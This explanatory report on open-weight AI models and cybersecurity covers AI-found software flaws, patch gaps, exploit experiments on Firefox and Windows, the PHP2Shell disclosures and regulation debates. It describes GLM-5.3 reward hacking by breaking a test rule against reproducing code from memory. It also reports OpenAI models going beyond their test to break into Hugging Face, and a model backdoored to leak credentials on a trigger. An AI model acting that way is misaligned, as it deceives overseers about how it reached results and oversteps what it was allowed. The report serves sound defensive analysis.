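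Defenders outside the United States have a stronger case for using open-weight models. The June order targeted all foreign nationals, so their access to the best American models depends on US policy as well as on Anthropic's or OpenAI's approval. But defenders who rely on Chinese models could similarly lose access to future versions. According to the newsletter siliconsandstudio, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, compared with 36.5% for American ones. Downloads don't show how many people use a model for security, or use it at all.

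The two approaches can also complement each other. Vetted defenders can use the best closed models first, and defenders who weren't selected for that access can use open-weight models later.

### False reports, scarce maintainers and uninstalled fixes

A cheap model lets many more people look for flaws, including people who don't check the results before reporting them. Anthropic says maintainers used to receive mostly "slop" from language models and now receive high-quality reports, but in an earlier update it described a large number of poor AI-generated reports. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

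Checking reports first helps, but it takes skilled people, because few crashes turn out to be new flaws and somebody has to sort through them. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376, or about one in six. The firms judged 94.2% of those valid, but Anthropic's definition of a valid finding includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. Someone running an open-weight model alone has no outside firm to check its findings.

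OSS Scanner avoids this delay by sending reports without human review. Projects learn about flaws sooner, but their maintainers have to check the reports themselves.

Findings can also become redundant while they wait to be reported. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's ledger and found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck expects this to happen more often as unreported findings age and other people discover the same flaws. Capable open-weight models let more people search the same code, so maintainers may receive more duplicate reports.

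A patch protects nobody until users install it. If a scan finds a group of equally dangerous flaws that affect the same users, the share of the danger that repairs remove is roughly:

share removed = share of flaws with a patch × share of users who install the patches

In Anthropic's November figures, 12.4% of the vulnerabilities had been patched. If, for illustration, 60% of users had installed every patch, the patches would have removed only about 7% of the danger. An open-weight model could help a library identify which machines need the Shelfmark update, but a branch with one part-time technician would still need someone to install it.

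### Adopting an open-weight model safely

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for organisations that run open-weight models, which Scovetta (2026) introduced for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that the main warning is that these organisations may have to provide safeguards and monitoring that a closed model's developer would otherwise handle. Microsoft and NVIDIA argue that the risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, and they don't regard open weights as dangerous in themselves.

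The guidance covers 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, bias, and the way people interact with AI. Its advice on tampering is especially relevant to security teams. Someone could alter a model before an organisation downloads it, weakening its safeguards without making it any worse at its job. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore recommend checking where a model came from before testing how it behaves. If the developer has signed the file cryptographically, the organisation can confirm that it matches the original. If not, the organisation should record the model's integrity as an unresolved risk.

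Behavioural tests can easily miss tampering. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery trained a small open model to give away a project's credentials when it encountered a particular trigger. A test that didn't include the trigger would find nothing wrong. Checking the developer's signature would reveal any change to the file after it was signed, but it can't show that the developer's original was safe.

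Even a genuine copy of GLM-5.3 may break a user's rules in ways its answers don't reveal. When the model broke Irregular's rule against reproducing code from memory during testing, it still reached correct answers, so anyone who checked only the answers would have missed the violation. Irregular considers this a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets the result a test rewards by breaking the test's rules.

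This shows that GLM-5.3 can ignore an explicit rule, not that it does so more often than closed models. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face also went far beyond the test they had been given. Pogorelec reports that Irregular advises testing how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more access or independence, and monitoring its reasoning as well as its actions and results. A library that lets GLM-5.3 study its logs would also be wise to give it an account that can't open readers' records, instead of just telling it not to look at them.

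## Have open-weight models made attacks worse?

Public evidence does not yet show that open-weight models have made real attacks more common or more damaging, though tests show that they could. In an experiment published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 built attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, before the latest security fixes had reached users. But a closed model helped find one of the worst flaws disclosed that month, and by the end of October security companies had reported only a few dozen break-ins through that flaw. Criminal use of open-weight models will be hard to detect, because a model running on a private server leaves no records with its developer.

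### Discovery, disclosure, exploitation and harm

Reports about AI and hacking often conflate four events. For example, a researcher finds the renewal bug in Shelfmark, the maintainers announce it, somebody uses it to attack a library, and readers' addresses are offered for sale. Each event needs its own evidence, and many flaws are never used in an attack.

| Event | Evidence needed | Common mistake |
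|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A test that reproduces the flaw, or the maintainers' confirmation | Counting a model's unchecked reports |
| Disclosure | A public advisory, usually with a CVE number | Treating a rise in disclosures as a rise in attacks |
| Exploitation | Records from a real system showing that an attacker succeeded | Counting attempts as successes |
| Harm | An account from a victim or investigator of what the attacker stole, damaged or interrupted | Assuming that every break-in causes a serious loss |

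A rise in disclosures can be good news if defenders are finding old flaws before attackers do. It also carries a risk, since attackers can learn where to look from every disclosure.

To blame an open-weight model for an attack, investigators also need to know which model the attacker used and have some reason to think the attack would have failed or required more resources without it. If an attacker only uses GLM-5.3 to tidy up an exploit that already works, the model has hardly made the attack worse.

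### How long a published fix leaves users exposed

The patch gap has two parts. In open-source software, a fix usually becomes visible when a developer adds it to the public code, which can be weeks before the maintainers release a version that contains it. Users then have to install that version.

The gap used to matter less, because turning a fix into an exploit took skilled people a long time. WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. When the security company Mandiant examined 25 such flaws in 2020, it found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

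*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much Anthropic's models could speed up writing exploits for flaws that already have a public fix. The test used 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. The median time from a fix becoming public to its release was 19 days. Given only what an attacker could have seen, Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the 18 flaws. The first took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each.

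Those exploits worked on one component running by itself, so an attack on a real user would also have to get past the browser's other protections. However, Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox because it is close to the best case for defenders. It downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to install them, while updates to most software reach users more slowly.

They also tested the models on 21 fixes to Windows, whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview used eight of the fixes to build attacks that took full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. No other model built one. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those 14. A company that uses such ratings to decide which updates can wait may therefore be delaying the wrong ones.

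A simple calculation shows what faster exploits change:

days exposed = days until the user has the fix − days needed to build the exploit

Users are exposed from the time an exploit is ready until they install the fix. If a fix reaches users after 19 days and an exploit takes two, they are exposed for 17 days even if they install the update immediately. If the exploit takes 30 days, users who update immediately are never exposed.

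| User | Days until the user has the fix | Days exposed if the exploit takes 2 days | Days exposed if it takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox user, median fix, updates at once | 19 | 17 | 0 |
| Firefox user, fix released within a week | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Managed Windows computer, forced to restart on day 11 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Shelfmark's small branch, updates after three months | 92 | 90 | 62 |

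The small branch was already exposed for two months under the old conditions, and faster exploits add four weeks. People who update promptly lose the most, because they used to be safe. Judging by the table, attackers also have little left to gain from speed. Cutting the exploit time from two days to half a day would add only a day and a half of exposure, while releasing the fix within a week instead of 19 days would remove 12 days.

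An attack is possible on these days, but it happens only if someone builds the exploit and uses it. Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

Some real attacks have had similar timing. GitLab, whose software many organisations use to store and manage their code, fixed a critical flaw on 17 August 2026. SecurityWeek's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that attackers began exploiting it about two days after it became public. The attacks began more than a week before anyone could download GLM-5.3, so a fast exploit does not by itself show that attackers are using that model.

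### Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports on a similar test by Epoch AI, this time with an open-weight model and the whole browser. Epoch AI tested whether an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources could use GLM-5.3 to attack the current version of Firefox, with only the information that was public when that version came out.

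GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each one, it produced a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer, and the visitor only had to open the page. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

Ament and colleagues described the task as a security exercise, and no company hosting the model, including Z.ai, refused or blocked the work. They add that their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. The lack of refusals fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits when the request stated no malicious purpose.

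The $1,000 figure covers the computing for one successful attack after the preparation was complete. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A criminal wouldn't have to repeat all the research but would have to pay for some preparation, so a first attack would probably cost somewhere between $1,000 and $17,000. Either amount would be a modest expense for an organised group but a large one for a teenager acting alone.

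The six-out-of-six result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw that they shared, so they were not independent successes. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it in the release of 27 October, which should make the next attack harder. Studying published fixes was not enough for these attacks, so the experiment measures a mixture of N-day and zero-day skill.

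Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although Epoch AI also spent around $100,000 on them. Ament and colleagues think the attacks might succeed with better instructions or a stronger model. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out a few days later.

They make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall. They advise shortening the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users, for example by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome both now release updates every week, but an attacker who can build an exploit in less than two days would still have most of the week to use it.

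### The disclosures of October 2026

By late October 2026, some people were calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026) traces the name to a rush of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, especially in PHP and GitLab, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

Nearly 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). On 21 October, PHP's maintainers released fixes for PHP2Shell, a group of flaws that let an attacker take over a server without a password. The flaws have two CVE numbers, each with a severity of 9.2 out of 10. They were in PHP itself, so a website could be vulnerable even if its own code was faultless.

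The security company Wiz found both. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) explain in *PHP2Shell* that the underlying mistakes had been in the code for decades, but that proving they were exploitable was close to the limit of what human researchers could do. They credit "frontier AI models" with making it practical, and say Wiz could adapt working exploits to several popular website systems within hours.

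A second company, Calif, found one of the flaws independently. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. OpenAI spent two months coordinating the response with PHP's maintainers and other companies. The best-documented discovery of the month was therefore made by defenders using a closed model, and any part an open-weight model played in finding PHP2Shell is undocumented.

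GitLab had to fix two flaws with the maximum severity score of 10 in October. eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026) warned that the fixes of 12 October did not cover the second flaw. Dowling's *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (2026) notes that the second flaw had been in the software since 2014 and affected organisations that run GitLab on their own servers. It is less clear than in the PHP case who found the GitLab flaws and whether they used AI.

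### What attackers did with the flaws

The evidence about PHP2Shell changed almost daily, which explains why reports from the same week disagree.

| Date | Event | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | First attempts to exploit the flaws | Attempts only |
| 21 October | PHP's maintainers release the fixes | Disclosure |
| 22 October | Officials in several countries know of no confirmed break-ins | No known exploitation |
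| 24 October | Attackers run commands on decoy servers | Successful exploitation of decoys |
| 26 October | A US agency lists the flaws as exploited; the security company Dream reports 25 hacked servers | Exploitation of real systems |
| 28 October | Palo Alto Networks confirms attacks on its equipment | Exploitation confirmed by a vendor |

In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to four days before the fixes and the start of mass activity to shortly after them. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that the maintainers scheduled an emergency release because of a leak, and the leak may explain the early attempts. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's statement that AI found the problem before attackers did, which is compatible with the early attempts if the attackers learned of the flaws from the leak.

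The decoy servers belonged to Adel Karimi, who works on detecting attacks at the AI company Perplexity. The decoys recorded attackers running 35 commands on three machines. Drawing on Karimi's work, Constantin (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* that the decoys had a set-up that makes this attack easier, and that the evidence matched only one of the two flaws. The decoys therefore show that the attack can work in practice, but not how often it works elsewhere.

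There is less evidence of real damage. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese operation that took over 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Three were in a network affiliated with the US government, where the attacker also collected login details. The attacker combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw that had been public since May. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that another company, GreyNoise, had seen at least six successful attacks by 29 October.

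Dream did not name the maker of the firewalls the attacker had taken over. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) suggested it could be Palo Alto Networks, which had just confirmed attacks on its equipment. That company's products contain PHP, so its customers had to wait for both PHP and Palo Alto Networks to release fixes. For some versions, Palo Alto Networks did not expect to release its fix until 30 October, nine days after PHP's. Customers using those versions could not have protected themselves in the meantime by updating promptly, although the company suggested other ways to reduce the risk.

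A few dozen known victims is a small number for a flaw in software that runs most of the web. The count is a minimum because it includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported within about a week. Much of the visible disruption came from precautions. Wikipedia took some services offline while it installed the fixes, and so did the operators of 32 UK government services, most of which showed no sign of a break-in.

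In the clearest case involving the October GitLab flaws, the Alpine Linux project rebuilt its GitLab server after someone tried to exploit it, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026). The project then discovered that updating GitLab had not been enough, because the flaw was in Ruby, the programming language GitLab uses, and Alpine's copy of Ruby was still vulnerable.

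### How much can investigators trace to open weights?

No attack since September 2026 has a firm public attribution to an open-weight model. Two investigations from October show how close the evidence comes.

Dream found that the attacker behind the operation against the 25 servers had installed Claude Code and set up an AI-powered attack platform. Claude Code can run other developers' models, as it did in Z.ai's tests of GLM-5.3. An operator in China might well prefer a Chinese model, and the leading ones are mostly open-weight. But finding a tool on an attacker's server doesn't show what the tool did, or whether the attack would have failed without it. The attacker could study the published PHP fixes, and had about 40 custom scripts for use after breaking in, which suggests some skill.

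VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes a single operator who used AI agents in 66 separate operations over 16 days and reached 48 systems. If the account is accurate, it is good evidence that AI has let one person carry out attacks that would once have taken a team, but it implicates open-weight models only if the agents were running on one.

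The largest loss of the month, the theft of billions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, also doesn't show whether open-weight models have made attacks worse. Lambert mentions the theft but cautions that the cryptocurrency industry has always suffered large hacks and is a poor place to look for new kinds of harm. The Jerusalem Post reported in November 2026 that the thieves had hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, but that doesn't show which model, if any, they were running themselves.

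In Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues judge that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious people can do. They base this risk assessment on tests and do not present it as a record of attacks.

### Why missing evidence is weak evidence

Companies that host closed models can search their records for signs of crime, and Anthropic has published several accounts of attackers who used Claude. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible until OpenAI identified its own. Nobody can search records or identify the model in this way when a criminal runs a copy of GLM-5.3 on their own server.

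*GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, a June 2026 warning by security researcher Joshua Saxe, centres on a hidden risk for attackers who use closed models. Saxe argued that even if they kept their accounts open and got the model to help, the company had a record of their methods, goals and targets, and could give it to defenders later. A model that runs on eight data-centre chips "in a warehouse somewhere" removes that risk.

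If Saxe is right, published cases will overstate the share of attacks that use closed models, because developers can detect those attacks. The open-weight cases that become public will mostly involve careless attackers. VULONE, for example, learned about the 66 operations only because the operator had left a server exposed to the internet.

The effect on what an observer should believe can be put in numbers, though the ones here are invented. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals widely use open-weight models. If they do, the analyst expects a 60% chance that three months will pass without a confirmed case. If they don't, that chance is 95%. After three months with no confirmed case, the analyst's estimate should fall to 39%:

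0.5 × 0.60 ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.39

If developers could watch all use of their models, so that widespread crime had only a 10% chance of going unnoticed for three months, the same lack of cases would cut the estimate from 50% to just under 10%. A lack of cases is evidence against widespread crime in both situations, but it is much weaker evidence when nobody can monitor how the models are used.

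Companies that host open-weight models may keep their own records, but Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox did not trigger safeguards at any host it used.

If open-weight models had made attacks much worse, victims, insurers and the companies that clean up after break-ins would see more incidents, even if they couldn't tell which model was used. Lambert cites a report in The Wall Street Journal that the cleanup companies were already strained in October. But closed models also improved this year, and the disclosures created urgent work, so the strain can't be attributed to open-weight models alone.

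### Saxe and Lambert

Saxe expected GLM-5.2 to remove most of the practical obstacles that had kept attackers from seriously using AI agents. Saxe's warning applied to break-ins, in which one person could supervise several agents, and to writing malware, searching for zero-days, and running long romance and investment scams. Saxe also predicted an underground market for private access to open-weight models, much like the existing markets for stolen passwords and malware.

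Saxe's warning about GLM-5.2 was probably premature. Saxe relied on users' reports that the model was about as good as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at this sort of work, but in government tests published in July it was well behind both at building exploits. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro fit Saxe's description better, and the argument about records applies to any model that people can run privately.

Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, took nearly the opposite position in early October. By then, GLM-5.3 had reached roughly the level of Mythos Preview and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet there was little public sign that much had changed. Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. Lambert thought incidents would have increased because existing trends sped up, but without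 a sudden jump, and that predictions of disaster could now be tested against events.

This test has two problems. A month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and much of what they did with it would be invisible. GLM-5.3 also arrived after defenders had spent more than four months using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws. They would have had no such head start if Mythos had been released openly in April, so a calm September doesn't show what would have happened in May. The head start may have made less difference than Anthropic hoped, though, because most of the open-source flaws it had reported still had no known patch in November.

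On 30 October, after the PHP and GitLab disclosures, Lambert partly revised the argument. Lambert still largely stood by the earlier post but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" had been the wrong word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software. Lambert also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability without predicting catastrophe. The revised post distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder, which has happened, and public infrastructure failing, which Lambert judged had not.

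Lambert used Epoch AI's experiment to explain why a dangerous exploit doesn't necessarily cause much harm. The attacker still has to set up a website and get Firefox users to visit it, and each step can fail. This is a fair point about one exploit, but it is less reassuring about attacks in general, because Saxe worried that agents would help with many steps of an attack at once. The operator VULONE describes seems to have used agents in roughly that way.

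October's events don't clearly favour either Lambert or Saxe. Defenders found PHP2Shell first and had a fix ready within two months, which supports Lambert's confidence that people cope. But attackers were trying to use the flaws before the fix came out, and within a week of its release someone had used them to get into a government-affiliated network, which is the kind of speed Saxe had in mind.

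Saxe and Lambert agree on more than the titles of their pieces suggest. Saxe argues for getting AI to defenders as widely as possible, not for keeping strong models away from everyone, even if attackers sometimes reach closed models too. Saxe also notes that defenders had been fixing newly found flaws far faster than attackers exploited them. Lambert likewise thinks open models help balance the two sides. They mainly disagree about how quickly criminals will adopt what is already available. Saxe thought attackers would probably have their breakthrough with AI agents before the end of 2026.

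## Should the release of cyber-capable weights be restricted?

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union bans publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking. The EU requires developers of the largest models to test them and reduce serious risks, while US state laws mostly require disclosure. Few people in the dispute want a complete ban or no precautions at all. They disagree about how much testing should precede release, whether some models should stay closed, and whether limits are worthwhile when another country can publish a similar model. The events of June 2026 suggest that one country can keep the strongest models from foreigners for some months, but not much longer.

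### Publishing freely

In August, Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter supporting open weights. The letter compares them to open-source software, which the US military and federal agencies use for cybersecurity and other critical work. It argues that American leadership in AI will depend on a strong open ecosystem, not on one leading model. Dille (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has since asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models.

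The strongest security argument for unrestricted release comes from the break-in at Hugging Face. The company's investigators had to work within the usage policies of the closed models they tried, while the attacker faced no such limits. A restriction on open weights could put defenders at a similar disadvantage, because Shelfmark's maintainers would obey it and a thief might not.

Z.ai made a related argument when it launched GLM-5.3, writing that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces, according to Axios. Anyone can search open-source code for flaws, so Z.ai wants the people who maintain that code to have a strong model too.

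A model that helps defenders can also help attackers. Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding flaws during training, but the model also became much better at exploiting them, which the company had not intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Defenders also need time to fix the flaws a model finds, and attackers can exploit them in the meantime.

Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the US should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or it will leave the field to China. Businesses might well switch to a safer American model if it were good enough, but criminals would have no reason to. The policy would therefore reduce accidents and dependence on China more than deliberate attacks.

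### Testing first and releasing in stages

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that developers should release a model only as openly as they can show is safe. Government AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and publish test methods. Before a release, the developer would make a safety case, with precise claims about the model's safety, supporting evidence and an argument connecting the two. The form of release would depend on the safety case.

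| Result of the assessment | Form of release |
|---|---|
| Risk below the threshold | Anyone can download the weights |
| Risk above the threshold, but clear scientific benefit | Vetted researchers download the weights, or use the model in a sandbox without receiving them |
| No form of open release is safe enough | The weights stay private |

A sandbox is an isolated environment that the developer or another institution controls. The vetted downloads would follow the example of medical collections such as UK Biobank, which give data only to approved researchers. Özcan and colleagues expect most models to remain open and don't ask anyone to withdraw existing ones. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, and most of the world would then have no access to those models.

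This proposal avoids treating a small language model like one that can break into a company network. Its weakest part is the vetted download, because a single leak would make the weights public for good. If *n* institutions each had the same independent chance *p* of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 200 vetted institutions download the weights and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 87%. These numbers are invented, but they show why giving institutions access through a sandbox is much safer than allowing many vetted downloads.

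A test result can also become outdated. NSFOCUS raised GLM-5.2's CyberGym score by 16 points by using a better harness, and anyone can make such improvements after a model has passed its assessment. A threshold would therefore need a safety margin, and nobody knows how large it should be.

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 broadly resembled this proposal. But Z.ai set its own schedule and published no threshold, so the release doesn't show how well an independent standard would work.

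### Keeping the most capable models closed

Anthropic and OpenAI already withhold their strongest hacking models from the public. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders, intended to help them before attackers use AI on a large scale. A law could require other developers to do the same once a model reached a certain level of hacking ability.

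The best reason for doing so is that a developer can publish a withheld model later but can't take back a published one. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that publishing a model would do 10 units of net good, and a 20% chance that it would do 30 units of net harm. The expected value of publishing it now is:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

Suppose also that three months of testing would reveal which case is true, at a cost of 2 units of lost benefit. The developer could then publish only in the good case:

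0.8 × (10 − 2) = 6.4

Waiting is better here, even though publishing immediately would probably do good. The advantage of waiting depends on the tests being informative and on no rival publishing a similar model in the meantime. If a rival does publish one, most of the harm happens anyway.

A threshold would also miss some dangerous models. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan notes that malicious groups don't need the most advanced models to cause real harm, because mid-tier ones give them a meaningful advantage. Holding back only the strongest models would leave these groups with the mid-tier models they already have, although it could deny them a model that completes difficult exploits on its own.

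American law may be another obstacle. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban could be implemented and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

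### Accepting the spread and securing software

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) urges organisations to install updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access to important ones and prepare for break-ins.

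In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published on the legal and policy site Lawfare, Uren (2026) reads the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine these abilities to well-meaning people. Uren agrees and calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". But the warning does not mention open-weight models or take a position on restricting them. An agency could both recommend faster updates and support limits on release.

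Uren's main example is a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Over more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations of their usage policies. This is good evidence that models can't reliably distinguish criminal work from authorised testing when deciding what to refuse. However, both models are closed, so the case isn't evidence that restricting open weights would be useless.

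Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a similar warning on 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In *The Defender's Window*, a post that linked to GLM-5.3's launch page, he wrote that the latest open-weight model, due at the end of the month, seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He urged organisations to use AI to check their systems, work through known flaws and prepare for investigations before they need them, but did not ask for a ban on such releases.

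Brockman asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check a simple personal website. It found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. This case was unusually easy because one person owned the site and could approve every change. Shelfmark's maintainers might find flaws just as quickly, but several thousand libraries would still have to install the fixes.

The main advantage of securing software is that it helps no matter which model an attacker uses. But it is slow. Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the open-source flaws it had reported by November. Delaying the release of dangerous weights would give maintainers more time, so even people who think the spread of these weights is inevitable have a reason to slow it.

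### Who gains commercially from restrictions?

Closed developers would face less competition if governments restricted open weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 points on a general index of AI ability at $0.68 per task, while Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. A customer who can accept the slightly lower score pays less than a third as much.

This is the basis for the charge that warnings about open weights serve the companies that issue them. Microsoft's letter comes close to making that charge by presenting open models as a source of competition and control over technology. Brockman's post recommends several OpenAI products, though it says competitors offer alternatives. OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a new cybersecurity model, in the announcement that warned of a narrowing window for defenders.

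A commercial motive is a good reason to check a warning, but it doesn't make the warning false. The UK and US government institutes that measured the abilities of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 don't sell models. Supporters of open release have interests too. Özcan and colleagues point out that a company may publish weights to encourage adoption or increase demand for its other products. NVIDIA, whose chips run these models, has bought Hugging Face.

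### The June 2026 order as a test of futility

Many opponents of restrictions argue that one country's limits achieve nothing if developers elsewhere keep publishing. In June 2026 the US government limited foreign access to two closed models, and within days a Chinese company published a capable open-weight one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals; Anthropic switches both models off for everyone |
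| 13 June | Z.ai opens GLM-5.2 to subscribers |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 26 June | The government lets some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the remaining restrictions |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

There is no evidence that the order influenced Z.ai's release. Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers only a day after the order, so it must have done nearly all the work beforehand.

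A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but that the company understood officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model identified a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

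On 26 June the department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). According to DW, it lifted the remaining restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including proactively detecting and addressing security problems.

If Anthropic's account is right, the order did little to keep foreigners from the ability that had worried officials. GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws and remained available, and GLM-5.2, another capable model, came out a few days later. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, argued in July that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily.

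But GLM-5.2 was no substitute for Mythos 5 at harder work. CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a model from February. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports Z.ai's ExploitBench figures, in which GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks, but its weights were not released until November. If the US had kept Mythos 5 from foreigners throughout, the restriction would have made a difference for almost five months.

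That difference would not have been entirely beneficial. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected defenders and infrastructure providers, so the order mainly cut off people the company had already vetted.

The order is also an imperfect test of restrictions on weights. The government could reverse it in 18 days because Anthropic still controlled the models. A restriction on weights would have to apply before publication, and US officials have little direct power over a developer in Beijing. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

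Limits on closed models could also slow open-weight developers that train on those models' answers. On 8 September, NSA (2026) and two other US agencies warned that Chinese companies were doing this on an industrial scale. Fortune (2026) noted that AI companies' terms usually forbid the practice but that its legal status is unclear. It also reported the accusation that Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers. Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, so any effect was probably limited to the last part of training.

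The futility argument would be much weaker if the US and China agreed on restrictions, because together they could regulate most of the leading developers.

### What the law requires of open-weight developers

The EU's AI Act exempts many open models from some paperwork, but not those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. Developers must then test the model (including against deliberate misuse), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

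The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act bans the publication of weights. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. All developers of these models must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. The RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident.

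Thresholds based on training may miss models that are very good at hacking. A common estimate of the calculations used in training is:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used at a time × training tokens

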